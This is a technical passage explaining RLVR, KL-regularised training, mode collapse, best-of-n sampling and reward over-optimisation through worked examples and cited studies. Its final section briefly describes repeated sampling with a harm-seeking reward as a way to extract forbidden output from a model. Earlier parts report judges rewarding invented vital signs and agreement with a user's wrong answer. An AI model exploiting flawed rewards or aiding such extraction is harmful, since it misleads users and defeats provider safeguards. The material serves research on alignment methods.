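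A reliable checker also makes variety useful. If Lean rejects a proof, the model can try again, and one success in 256 attempts is enough to prove the theorem. Researchers therefore report *pass@1*, the share of single attempts that succeed, and *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each in 10% of attempts, while a trained model always solves the first and never the second. The base model then has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@256 of almost 100%, while the trained model has 50% on both.

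Real models show a milder version of this pattern. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at 256 attempts the base model had caught up, scoring 61.6% to the RLVR model's 61.4%. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a few of the later successes may be lucky guesses, which are much less likely with Lean proofs.

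### What the training aims at

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, worked out what happens to the RLHF posterior when the reward is only ever 0 or 1. Each correct answer has its base probability multiplied by exp(1/β), and each wrong answer keeps its weight. If the base model is right in a share s of its attempts, the posterior is wrong in a share

(1 − s) / (1 − s + s · exp(1/β)).

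As β falls to zero, the share of wrong answers vanishes and the posterior becomes the filtered distribution, which is the base model restricted to correct answers. For a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts, answers sampled from the posterior are wrong 99.7% of the time at β = 1, but only 4.3% of the time at β = 0.1.

In the four-reply example, the ratio of C to D stays at 3 to 1 for every β, so their probabilities in the limit are 0.75 and 0.25, and the model doesn't collapse to a single reply. More generally, the limit contains every correct answer that the base model could produce. A model that reached it would solve every problem the base model can solve, on every attempt, so its pass@256 couldn't be lower than the base model's.

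Kruszewski and colleagues therefore blame the loss of variety on the mode-seeking behaviour of the reverse KL. To see how strong the effect is here, suppose C and D are correct, A and B are wrong, and β is 0.01. Compare a narrow model that returns C 99% of the time and D 1% with a varied model that keeps C and D at a ratio of 3 to 1 but returns A 1% of the time.

| Model | Reverse KL to the posterior | Forward KL from the posterior |
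|---|---|---|
| Narrow, always correct | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Varied, 1% wrong | 0.93 | 0.01 |

An error rate of 1% adds almost four times as much to the reverse KL as the near-total loss of D. The posterior gives A a probability of about e^−99, and the logarithm of that number enters the average every time the model returns A. As β shrinks, the contribution from errors grows in proportion to 1/β, while the contribution from dropping D stays the same. If the network can avoid only one of the two, minimising the reverse KL will make it drop D.

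### α-DPG

Kruszewski and colleagues take the filtered distribution as an explicit target and train towards it with a version of distributional policy gradient, the method that balanced the biographies. Their version, α-DPG, has a setting α that moves the divergence from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL as α approaches 1. Each sampled answer x gets the score

(p(x)/πθ(x))^(1−α) − 1,

where p is the filtered distribution. They cap this score at 10 to limit the noise from very rare answers.

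| α | Correct, ten times too rare | Correct, ten times too common | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | −0.68 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | −0.21 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | −0.002 | −1 |

At low α, a correct proof that the model generates too rarely scores much higher than one it generates too often. At α = 0.999, all correct proofs score practically the same, so the score is just the checker's output minus one, and training is close to plain reward maximisation.

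The divergence itself splits into a part for errors and a part for variety. If a share s of the model's answers is correct, then

divergence = (1 − s^α) / (α(1 − α)) + s^α · (divergence among correct answers only).

The first part penalises wrong answers. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the penalty tends to 0.11 as α approaches 0, and is 0.21 at α = 0.5 and 10 at α = 0.99. The second part stays finite as α rises, so at high α training pushes the model much harder to avoid errors than to keep its correct answers in proportion.

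Computing p(x) requires the normalising constant, which here is the base model's success rate on the problem. α-DPG estimates it from the four proofs it has just sampled for that problem, weighting each by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the current model. Using 128 base-model proofs for the estimate instead made no clear difference, although four proofs seem very few.

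### The Lean experiment

The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learnt by imitation to write Lean proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 solvable problems, held back another 200 for testing, and drew 256 proofs per test problem from each trained model. The last column of the table gives the entropy of the lemmas and earlier theorems that the proofs cite, as a measure of variety.

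| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Entropy of cited results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| Training on pass@k directly | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% | 2.92 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 2.54 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
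| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Like GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithms ReMax and GPG need no second network to estimate expected rewards. The test set has 200 problems, so one problem is half a percentage point of pass@256. With 256 attempts per problem, GRPO without a penalty solved 11 fewer problems than the untrained model, which overtook it at about 16 attempts. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. α-DPG at α = 0.25 solved four more problems than the untrained model and 15 more than GRPO, but its single attempts succeeded less often than GRPO's.

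Changing α thus shifts the balance between accuracy and coverage. It is less clear that α-DPG beats the alternatives at any given balance. The plain forward KL at α = 0 came within one problem of the best result, and GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs did slightly better than α-DPG at α = 0.9. The pass@256 figures are also noisy, falling from 86.0% to 81.5% and then rising to 83.5% between α = 0.96 and α = 0.98.

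The experiment is better evidence for the method than for the explanation based on the reverse KL. The GRPO run that lost 11 problems had β = 0, so it had no penalty and no posterior to approximate. A reverse KL to the filtered distribution would also be infinite for any softmax model. The GRPO run with a penalty lost no coverage. These results fit a simpler explanation, that variety disappears when nothing in the objective preserves it. Kruszewski and colleagues also leave open whether the divergence matters because it changes the best solution the network can reach or because it changes the path training takes.

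### Is the target itself too narrow?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues put the blame on the target. For any two texts, the posterior satisfies

ln(π*(x)/π*(y)) = ln(π0(x)/π0(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β.

When β is small, even a slight difference in reward gives the higher-reward text nearly all the probability. For example, if two texts are equally likely under the base model, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.001 (a common setting), the higher-reward text becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, a correct answer that was rare under the base model stays rare relative to the common ones, whatever β is.

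When two texts differ in both reward and base probability, β determines which is more probable under the posterior. In the original example, A has a reward of 0 and a base probability of 0.50, while D has a reward of 2 and a base probability of 0.05. They are equally probable at β = 2/ln 10 ≈ 0.87. A is more probable above that value, and D below it.

A ratio of 3 to 1 between C and D is hardly a collapse, but the ratio between real proofs can be much larger. If two proofs each have 100 tokens, with geometric mean token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the first is about 130,000 times as likely as the second. A user who samples from the filtered distribution would almost never see the second proof, although Lean accepts both.

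The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, *mode anchored reward augmentation* (MARA), changes the rewards so that good answers become equally likely. In each batch it picks the answers whose reward reaches a threshold, and among these it chooses as the anchor z the one with the highest base probability. Every good answer x then gets the reward

r(z) + β · (ln π0(z) − ln π0(x)).

Substituting this into the posterior formula cancels the factor π0(x) and gives each good answer the same weight, π0(z)·exp(r(z)/β). With a threshold of 2, C is the anchor, and D's reward rises from 2 to 2 + β·ln 3. At β = 1, D's reward is 3.10, and the target probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.14, 0.23, 0.31 and 0.31. At β = 0.1, D's reward is 2.11, and C and D get one half each. The smaller bonus is enough because a small β makes the posterior very sensitive to rewards.

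GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. By the end of ordinary training, all runs but one gave a single answer, and for most of them it was 1, the base model's more likely answer. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and kept the format. On open-ended chat requests, Qwen3-1.7B trained with MARA scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in its training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It gave 4.1 distinct kinds of answer per prompt and GRPO gave 4.0, a difference well within the margin of error. A variant with a forward KL penalty did better on both measures, scoring 1.60 and giving 4.6 kinds of answer.

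But MARA also removes the influence of the base model's probabilities among all texts above the threshold. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, those probabilities kept sensible text more likely than gibberish. A Lean proof remains valid when padded with pointless steps, and there are vastly more padded proofs than clean ones, so a model that fully reached MARA's target would mostly write padded proofs. Training that starts from a good base model and stops early won't get close to that target, but then the output stays sensible because training is incomplete, not because the target favours sensible text.

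### Whether the two accounts conflict

Both groups derive the same target for a checker's rewards, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. GX-Chen and colleagues explain why rare correct answers don't become more common relative to frequent ones, and why even perfectly successful training on a reward model's finely graded scores can end in a single answer. Their account can't explain why the model trained with GRPO solved fewer Lean problems than the untrained model, because the filtered distribution would solve at least as many. Nor does it fully explain their own test with two integers, because any runs that settled on 2 can't have been following a target that favours 1.

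Kruszewski and colleagues try to explain this kind of shortfall, but their argument applies only when the network can't match the target. When Go and colleagues used reverse KL to train a network that could match the target, its outputs lost variety early in training and later recovered it.

The four replies suggest a third cause, which needs neither a narrow target nor a limited network. Give C and D a reward of 1 and A and B a reward of 0, set β to zero, and treat the four logits as freely adjustable. Gradient ascent on the average reward changes each logit at a rate equal to the reply's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. At the start, C's logit rises at a rate of 0.15 · 0.8 = 0.12 and D's at only 0.05 · 0.8 = 0.04, simply because the model produces C more often. Following these rates exactly gives:

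| Share of correct replies | C | D | Ratio of C to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| 50% | 43% | 7.1% | 6 |
| 90% | 86% | 3.7% | 23 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.9% | 112 |

D first becomes more common and then fades, although it is as correct as C and the calculation has no noise. With β at zero, nothing returns the ratio to 3 to 1, whereas any positive β would do so in a long enough run. Real networks share weights between answers, so they won't follow these numbers, but answers that are common early on have the same advantage.

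Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found a related effect of random sampling. They trained a one-layer network to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes, where many pairs of nodes have several valid paths between them. They proved that, without a KL penalty, variety keeps declining on average even after every path the model writes is correct. Training raises the probability of whichever correct path is sampled, and a path that becomes rare by chance is seldom sampled again. In their experiments, the model ended with one path per pair. A KL penalty preserved many paths but limited accuracy, more so when the base model was weak. The proof assumes an algorithm that doesn't subtract the average reward, as GRPO does. With GRPO, the scores are zero when all answers in a group are correct, so this decline stops.

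*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, favours the explanation based on reverse KL. It argues that GRPO pushes the model towards the single answer with the highest reward, and it adds a term that makes the model's preferences within each group of sampled answers follow the softmax of their rewards. On optimisation problems such as finding short routes, this raised average solution quality from GRPO's 40.1% to 43.9%. Rewards on these problems are graded, so there can be a single best answer, whereas a yes-or-no checker typically leaves many answers tied. The added term also does not depend on the base model and gives equal shares to answers with equal rewards, much as MARA does, so the improvement could come from the new target as well as from the new divergence.

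### The penalty in actual training code

The argument so far assumes that training follows the gradient of J, but popular software often doesn't. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the two usual ways to estimate the KL penalty from sampled tokens. With ρ for the token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the current model, they are

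K1 = −ln ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

Suppose the current model gives two tokens probability 0.5 each, and the base model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.14, which is the correct reverse KL. K3 is never negative and varies less, so many programmers prefer it.

An estimator of the penalty can have the right average but the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for each text and the chance of sampling that text, and both affect the penalty. Software that subtracts the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in sampling, while software that adds it to the training loss and differentiates it accounts only for the change in the estimate.

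| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or total collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of a forward KL at each token | Stable |

K1 in the loss contributes nothing on average, because the average of ∇ ln πθ(x) over the model's own texts is zero. A developer who uses it has unknowingly set β to zero and added noise. GRPO usually uses K3 in the loss. This keeps the model near the base model, but through a forward KL for each token, so the result is no longer variational inference towards the RLHF posterior.

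Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics at β = 0.05. Putting the K1 estimate of the KL penalty in the reward outperformed putting the K3 estimate in the loss by a relative 6% on problems similar to the training set and 19% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. The placement of the KL term therefore affected both models, but Qwen gained more on science and Llama gained more on mathematics.

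Many developers leave the penalty out. Kruszewski and colleagues used β = 0 by default, following earlier work on verifiable rewards. One of the original reasons for a penalty was to keep the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, and a reliable checker removes that reason. Shah and colleagues found that larger β lowered accuracy. But when the copy of the model that wrote the answers was 5 to 20 updates behind the copy being trained, as is common in large runs, training became unstable without a penalty, while K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept it stable.

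### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RLVR mostly makes a model's likeliest answers likelier still, a sampler might do the same with no training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power and normalised:

π0(x)^4 / Z.

The distribution proportional to π0(x)^4 is the RLHF posterior with the base model's own log-probability as the reward and β = 1/3, because π0(x)^4 = π0(x) · exp(3 · ln π0(x)). Sampling from it needs no checker, but it helps only if the base model's more probable answers are also better. For the four replies, it gives A a probability of 0.88, and the average reward drops from 0.7 to 0.13.

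Lowering the temperature differs from squaring the probabilities of complete texts because it sharpens the distribution of each token without regard to what can follow. For example, a proof might begin with "Let", which leads to one complete text with probability 0.4, or with "Suppose", which leads to three with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts gives "Let" a weight of 0.16 and "Suppose" a weight of 3 · 0.04 = 0.12, so "Let" comes first 57% of the time. A temperature of one half squares the first-token probabilities, which are 0.4 and 0.6, so "Let" comes first only 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of complete texts gives more weight to a first step that leads to one very likely proof than to one that leads to several less likely proofs.

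Karan and Du sample from this distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo. After adding each block of 192 tokens, the sampler repeats the following step ten times. It picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the rewrite with a probability that depends on how likely the old and new versions are. For answers of 679 tokens, the average on the MATH500 competition problems, the sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiplier is proportional to answer length, so with the same settings it would be about 85 for an answer of 6,500 tokens.

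| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Fourth power | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The sampler came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training didn't include. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k. However, low temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement and adds no computation. The largest advantage over GRPO, 73.2% against 13.4% on programming with Phi-3.5-mini, is mainly evidence that this GRPO run went badly, since it ended below the base model's 21.3%.

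Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on newer models and harder problems. Compared with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, the fourth power added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500, which left it roughly 10 points behind RLVR. On the AIME it brought no consistent gain:

| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6 | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Fourth power | 9.6% | 13.8% |
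| RLVR | 23.1% | 22.9% |

The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text is very probable under a language model, so a sampler that favours probable text will sometimes produce it. The chain may also have been too short for such long answers, in which case the samples didn't follow the intended distribution. The test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

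Better samplers can reduce the computation needed. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain with sequential Monte Carlo and reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites mainly around the tokens where the model is uncertain, because rewriting from a random position spends most of the computation on tokens that had few plausible alternatives. Neither method helps if the most probable answers are wrong.

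Zhang and colleagues also combined the base model with its RLVR-trained version during decoding. They compared the two models' most likely tokens at each step, used the trained model's token where they differed (about 4% of the time), and sampled from the base model everywhere else. This recovered 90% of RLVR's gain in pass@1. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though the lead over the base model is within the margin of error. Both models have to run at every token, so Zhang and colleagues offer the method as a diagnostic rather than a practical decoder. The results suggest that most of the accuracy gained through RLVR doesn't depend on the variety lost in training.

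## Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* draws n complete replies from the base model, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The reward model makes repeated attempts useful for tasks such as summarisation and chat, which have no equivalent of the Lean checker that identifies working proofs. The method needs no training beyond that of the reward model.

### The distribution it produces

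Selection makes high-scoring replies more common, so best-of-n has an output distribution of its own. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than reply x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than x only if all n draws do, which has probability F(x)^n. By the same reasoning, the winner scores strictly lower than x with probability F⁻(x)^n. If no two replies have the same reward, x therefore wins with probability

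F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n.

If several replies have the same reward, this is their total probability, and breaking ties at random divides it among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

For the four replies with n = 2, both draws are A with probability 0.5² = 0.25. Both are A or B with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so B is selected with probability 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. C and D share the remaining 0.36 in the base model's ratio of 3 to 1, giving 0.27 and 0.09. The average reward rises from 0.7 to 1.11, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.141. At β = 1, J (the average reward minus β times the KL) is therefore 0.969, compared with 0.700 for the base model and 1.027 for the posterior.

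### How far selection moves the output

A short argument limits the KL divergence for any base model and any reward. Picture each draw as a dart thrown at a line of length one again, now with one piece per reply instead of one per token. Arrange the pieces from the lowest reward on the left to the highest on the right. Best-of-n throws n darts and keeps the one furthest to the right. All n darts land to the left of a point u with probability u^n, so the kept dart has density n·u^(n−1), whereas a single dart has density 1 everywhere. The KL divergence between the two is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) for the kept dart, or ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, which gives

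ln n − (n−1)/n.

This is exact for the dart's position. The reply depends only on which piece the dart hits, and discarding the position within the piece can only lower a KL divergence, so for replies the formula is an upper bound. (For tied replies, cut their pieces into thin slices and shuffle them, and the argument still works.)

| n | Average reward | KL from base | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.110 | 0.141 | 0.193 |
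| 4 | 1.528 | 0.560 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 1.972 | 1.470 | 1.835 |
| 1000 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 5.909 |

Researchers had long treated the formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In the example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 5 = 1.609, its value when the model returns only C and D, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when n draws rarely contain the same reply twice, as with long answers, but it can be far off for short ones. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already much too high at n = 20. Published comparisons that rely on it therefore make best-of-n look worse than it is.

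The bound also shows how little best-of-n can change a model. Best-of-1000 has a KL divergence of at most 5.9 from the base model, whereas a model that always returns one reply with a base probability of one in a billion has a KL divergence of 20.7.

### When best-of-n matches the KL-regularised optimum

At a KL divergence of 0.141, the highest average reward that any distribution over the four replies can reach is 1.13, which the posterior with β ≈ 1.54 attains. Best-of-2 reaches 1.11 at the same divergence, though its probabilities differ somewhat from the posterior's.

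Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, explain the resemblance between best-of-n and RLHF. The density n·u^(n−1), where u is the reply's rank (the share of base-model replies that score no higher), equals n·exp((n−1)·ln u). This is the RLHF posterior with β = 1/(n−1) and ln u in place of the original reward. Apart from a correction for repeated draws, best-of-n is therefore the exact optimum of the RLHF objective for that reward.

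Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards. If the reward of C and D rose from 2 to 20, best-of-2 would behave exactly as before, while the posterior at β = 1 would almost never return A or B. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n harder to exploit, since a reply that scores far above the others is chosen no more often than one that scores slightly above them. But best-of-n also ignores any reliable information about how much better one reply is than another.

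The two distributions match exactly when the logarithm of the rank is linear in the original reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for a single output with distinct rewards, this is the only case in which they do. An exact match requires a continuous range of outputs, so for text the match can only be approximate. For d equally likely outputs with the ideal reward, the KL divergence between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

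The match between best-of-n and the optimum holds more widely for long texts. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) assume in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the model draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, that the reward is a sum over tokens, and that n = exp(m·δ) for a fixed δ. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by m, tends to zero as m grows. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this result to outputs in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of local terms.

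These theorems have little bearing on the values of n that people use, because they require n to grow exponentially with the length of the text. In an example from Yang and colleagues, δ is 0.11 and a text of ten tokens needs n ≈ 3. At the same δ, 100 tokens would need about 60,000 draws, and 500 tokens about 8 × 10^23. Their numerical checks, which used random probabilities and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, are more relevant. The divergence between best-of-n and the optimum stayed below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. But a real reward model's scores may not resemble random ones.

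### Selecting with a flawed reward

Best-of-n picks the reply with the highest score, and some replies score highly because the reward model overrates them. With enough draws, the chosen reply's true quality can fall while its score keeps rising. This is called *reward over-optimisation*, and it also affects reinforcement learning.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every setting, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, on which they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a small reward model, the *proxy*, and tracked the large one's score, the *gold* reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

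d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at the base model's level at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

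At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning had produced less improvement than best-of-n, and also less of the later damage. Training can change a model in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold reward.

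The KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence. It worked like stopping the run early, which fits Hilton's view in the debate about the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn, however, that this result may depend on their training settings. DPO also over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO's win rates follow the same formula as in reinforcement learning.

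More human comparisons raise the peak gold reward, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 replies per test prompt. The peak grew roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. This held for best-of-n and for replies reweighted by the exponentiated reward, which approximate the RLHF posterior. On that curve, raising M from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion would improve the peak as much as raising it from 600 to 300,000. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of M.

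### Coverage and the right number of draws

Best-of-n can choose poorly even when the reward model is accurate on average. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one reply in 10,000. The chance of drawing at least one such reply is 1% with 100 draws but 56% with 8,192, and best-of-n will probably select an overrated reply if one is drawn.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound. They compare best-of-n with some better model π* and define *coverage* as the average of π*(x)/π0(x) over replies from π*. A low value means that the base model already produces the good replies fairly often. For a model that always returns D it is 1/0.05 = 20, and for one that returns C and D in a ratio of 3 to 1 it is 5. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most

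(coverage · R)/n + ε·√n,

where R is the largest possible reward and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on base-model replies. The first term falls with n because more draws are more likely to include a good reply. The second rises because more draws also find more of the reward model's mistakes. With coverage 5, R = 2 and ε = 0.1, the expression is lowest at about n = 34. Halving the error moves the minimum to about 54. In practice nobody knows these quantities for a given prompt, so nobody knows the best n either.

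Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious sampler, which replaces the KL penalty with one that punishes large probability ratios more heavily. Its target is

π0(x) · max(0, r(x) − λ)/β,

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. A reply's weight now grows in proportion to its reward above λ and not exponentially, which limits how much a single overrated reply can gain. For the four replies at β = 1, λ is −0.3 and the probabilities are 0.15, 0.39, 0.345 and 0.115. The sampler estimates λ from n draws and then uses rejection sampling. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows, but the developer has to choose β.

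Both samplers were tested on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and a budget of 8,192 draws. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to a single draw.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Cautious sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

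With the weakest reward model, best-of-n did worse with 8,192 draws than with one. It matched the cautious sampler when using the two strongest reward models. The comparison slightly favours the cautious sampler, because Huang and colleagues tuned its β but not the n of best-of-n.

A developer can instead correct the reward before optimising against it. Experts usually label a sample of the base model's ordinary outputs, which rarely includes those the reward overrates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) proposes *envelope sampling* to choose the outputs for labelling. It starts from the model that optimising the flawed reward would produce and gives extra weight to that model's less likely outputs. The experts therefore see the kind of reward error that optimisation would exploit.

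In one test, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes and a larger Qwen model judged how complete they were. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Dandapanthula and colleagues revised the judge's instructions after examining eight notes labelled by GPT-5.6 Terra, not by physicians, then used DPO to train Qwen3-4B against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the base model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling.

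In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Each question had only two allowed answers, so the posterior could be computed exactly, without training. Any errors therefore came entirely from the target. Optimising the original judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the base model's own answers, the rate was still above 33%, while 256 envelope labels brought it down to 2.1%. Best-of-n selects for the same overrated outputs and should benefit from the same repair, though these experiments didn't include it.

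### What each answer costs

Best-of-n generates and scores n replies for every answer, whereas training costs a lot once and then a single draw per answer. Both need the reward model, so its cost doesn't affect the comparison. Training becomes cheaper after

(cost of training) / (extra cost of best-of-n per answer)

answers.

We can roughly estimate the compute for an RLHF run by counting the compute for generating one reply as one unit. By a common rule of thumb, running a network over a text takes about 2 operations per weight per token, and training on it takes about 6. Each reply in an RLHF run needs a pass to generate it, a pass through the reward model, a pass through the base model for the KL penalty, and a training step. If all the networks are the same size, that is 2 + 2 + 2 + 6 = 12 operations per weight per token, or 6 units. A run of two million replies, the length that Ziegler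 and colleagues used, takes 12 million units.

Best-of-16 takes 16 units for generation and 16 for scoring, 31 more than a single draw. Training therefore takes fewer units in total after about 390,000 answers. For best-of-4, the difference is 7 units and the break-even point is about 1.7 million answers. A service with a million users a day reaches either point within two days, but a researcher who needs 5,000 good answers doesn't reach either.

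This calculation assumes that the trained model is as good as best-of-n and that the first training run succeeds. A developer who tries five values of β has to train five times, and correcting the reward model means training again. With best-of-n, a new n or a new reward model takes effect with the next request. The n draws can also run in parallel, so users wait much less than n times as long. However, they can't read the answer as the model writes it, because the best draw isn't known until all n are complete.

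### Training a model to imitate its own best-of-n

A developer can also combine fine-tuning with best-of-n sampling by training the model so that a single sample follows the best-of-n distribution. The simplest way is to collect the highest-scoring reply from each set of n and fine-tune on those replies, as Meta did for Llama 2. This minimises the forward KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the model.

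BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, adds the reverse KL. The gradient of the reverse KL is that of ordinary RLHF with the rank-based reward and β = 1/(n−1), so existing reinforcement learning software can compute it. The rank of a reply is easy to estimate by drawing a few replies from the base model and counting how many score no higher. BOND was tested on one-sentence news summaries, with n = 8 and each rank estimated from 16 draws. An equal mix of the two divergences reduced both. It also raised the average rank of the model's summaries as much as the reverse KL alone did, while the forward KL alone raised it less. On Google's Gemma models, a version of BOND reached higher rewards at a given KL than standard reinforcement learning did.

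Beirami and colleagues list variational best-of-n, a method by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, alongside BOND. It uses the rank in the same way. As its name suggests, it treats the best-of-n distribution as the posterior and fits the model to it by variational inference.

Imitating best-of-n directly for a large n would require very many draws per training prompt. BOND avoids this by working in rounds. The better of two best-of-2 winners is the best of four draws, so a model that has learnt to imitate best-of-2 can reach best-of-4 by imitating its own best-of-2. Ten perfect rounds lead to best-of-1024, although each round compares only two replies at a time. As with repeated KL-penalised updates, the number of rounds determines how far the model moves, and adding more rounds will eventually take it past the peak that Gao and colleagues found.

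### Who controls the selection

Distillation also changes who can switch the improvement off. Best-of-n is part of the software around the model, so a company that serves the model over the internet can apply it to every request. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and sample a single reply from the unimproved base model. Distillation trains the improvement into the weights, so it takes effect under any ordinary decoder, although people who have the weights can still change it with further training.

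Users can also run their own selection on top of the provider's. Beirami and colleagues point out that best-of-n with a reward that favours harmful replies is an effective way to get forbidden output from a model. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, a user who sends the same request 1,000 times and keeps the most harmful reply has a 63% chance of success. The user doesn't need access to the weights or the decoder, but the provider must allow that many requests.

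## Steering each token by predicted reward

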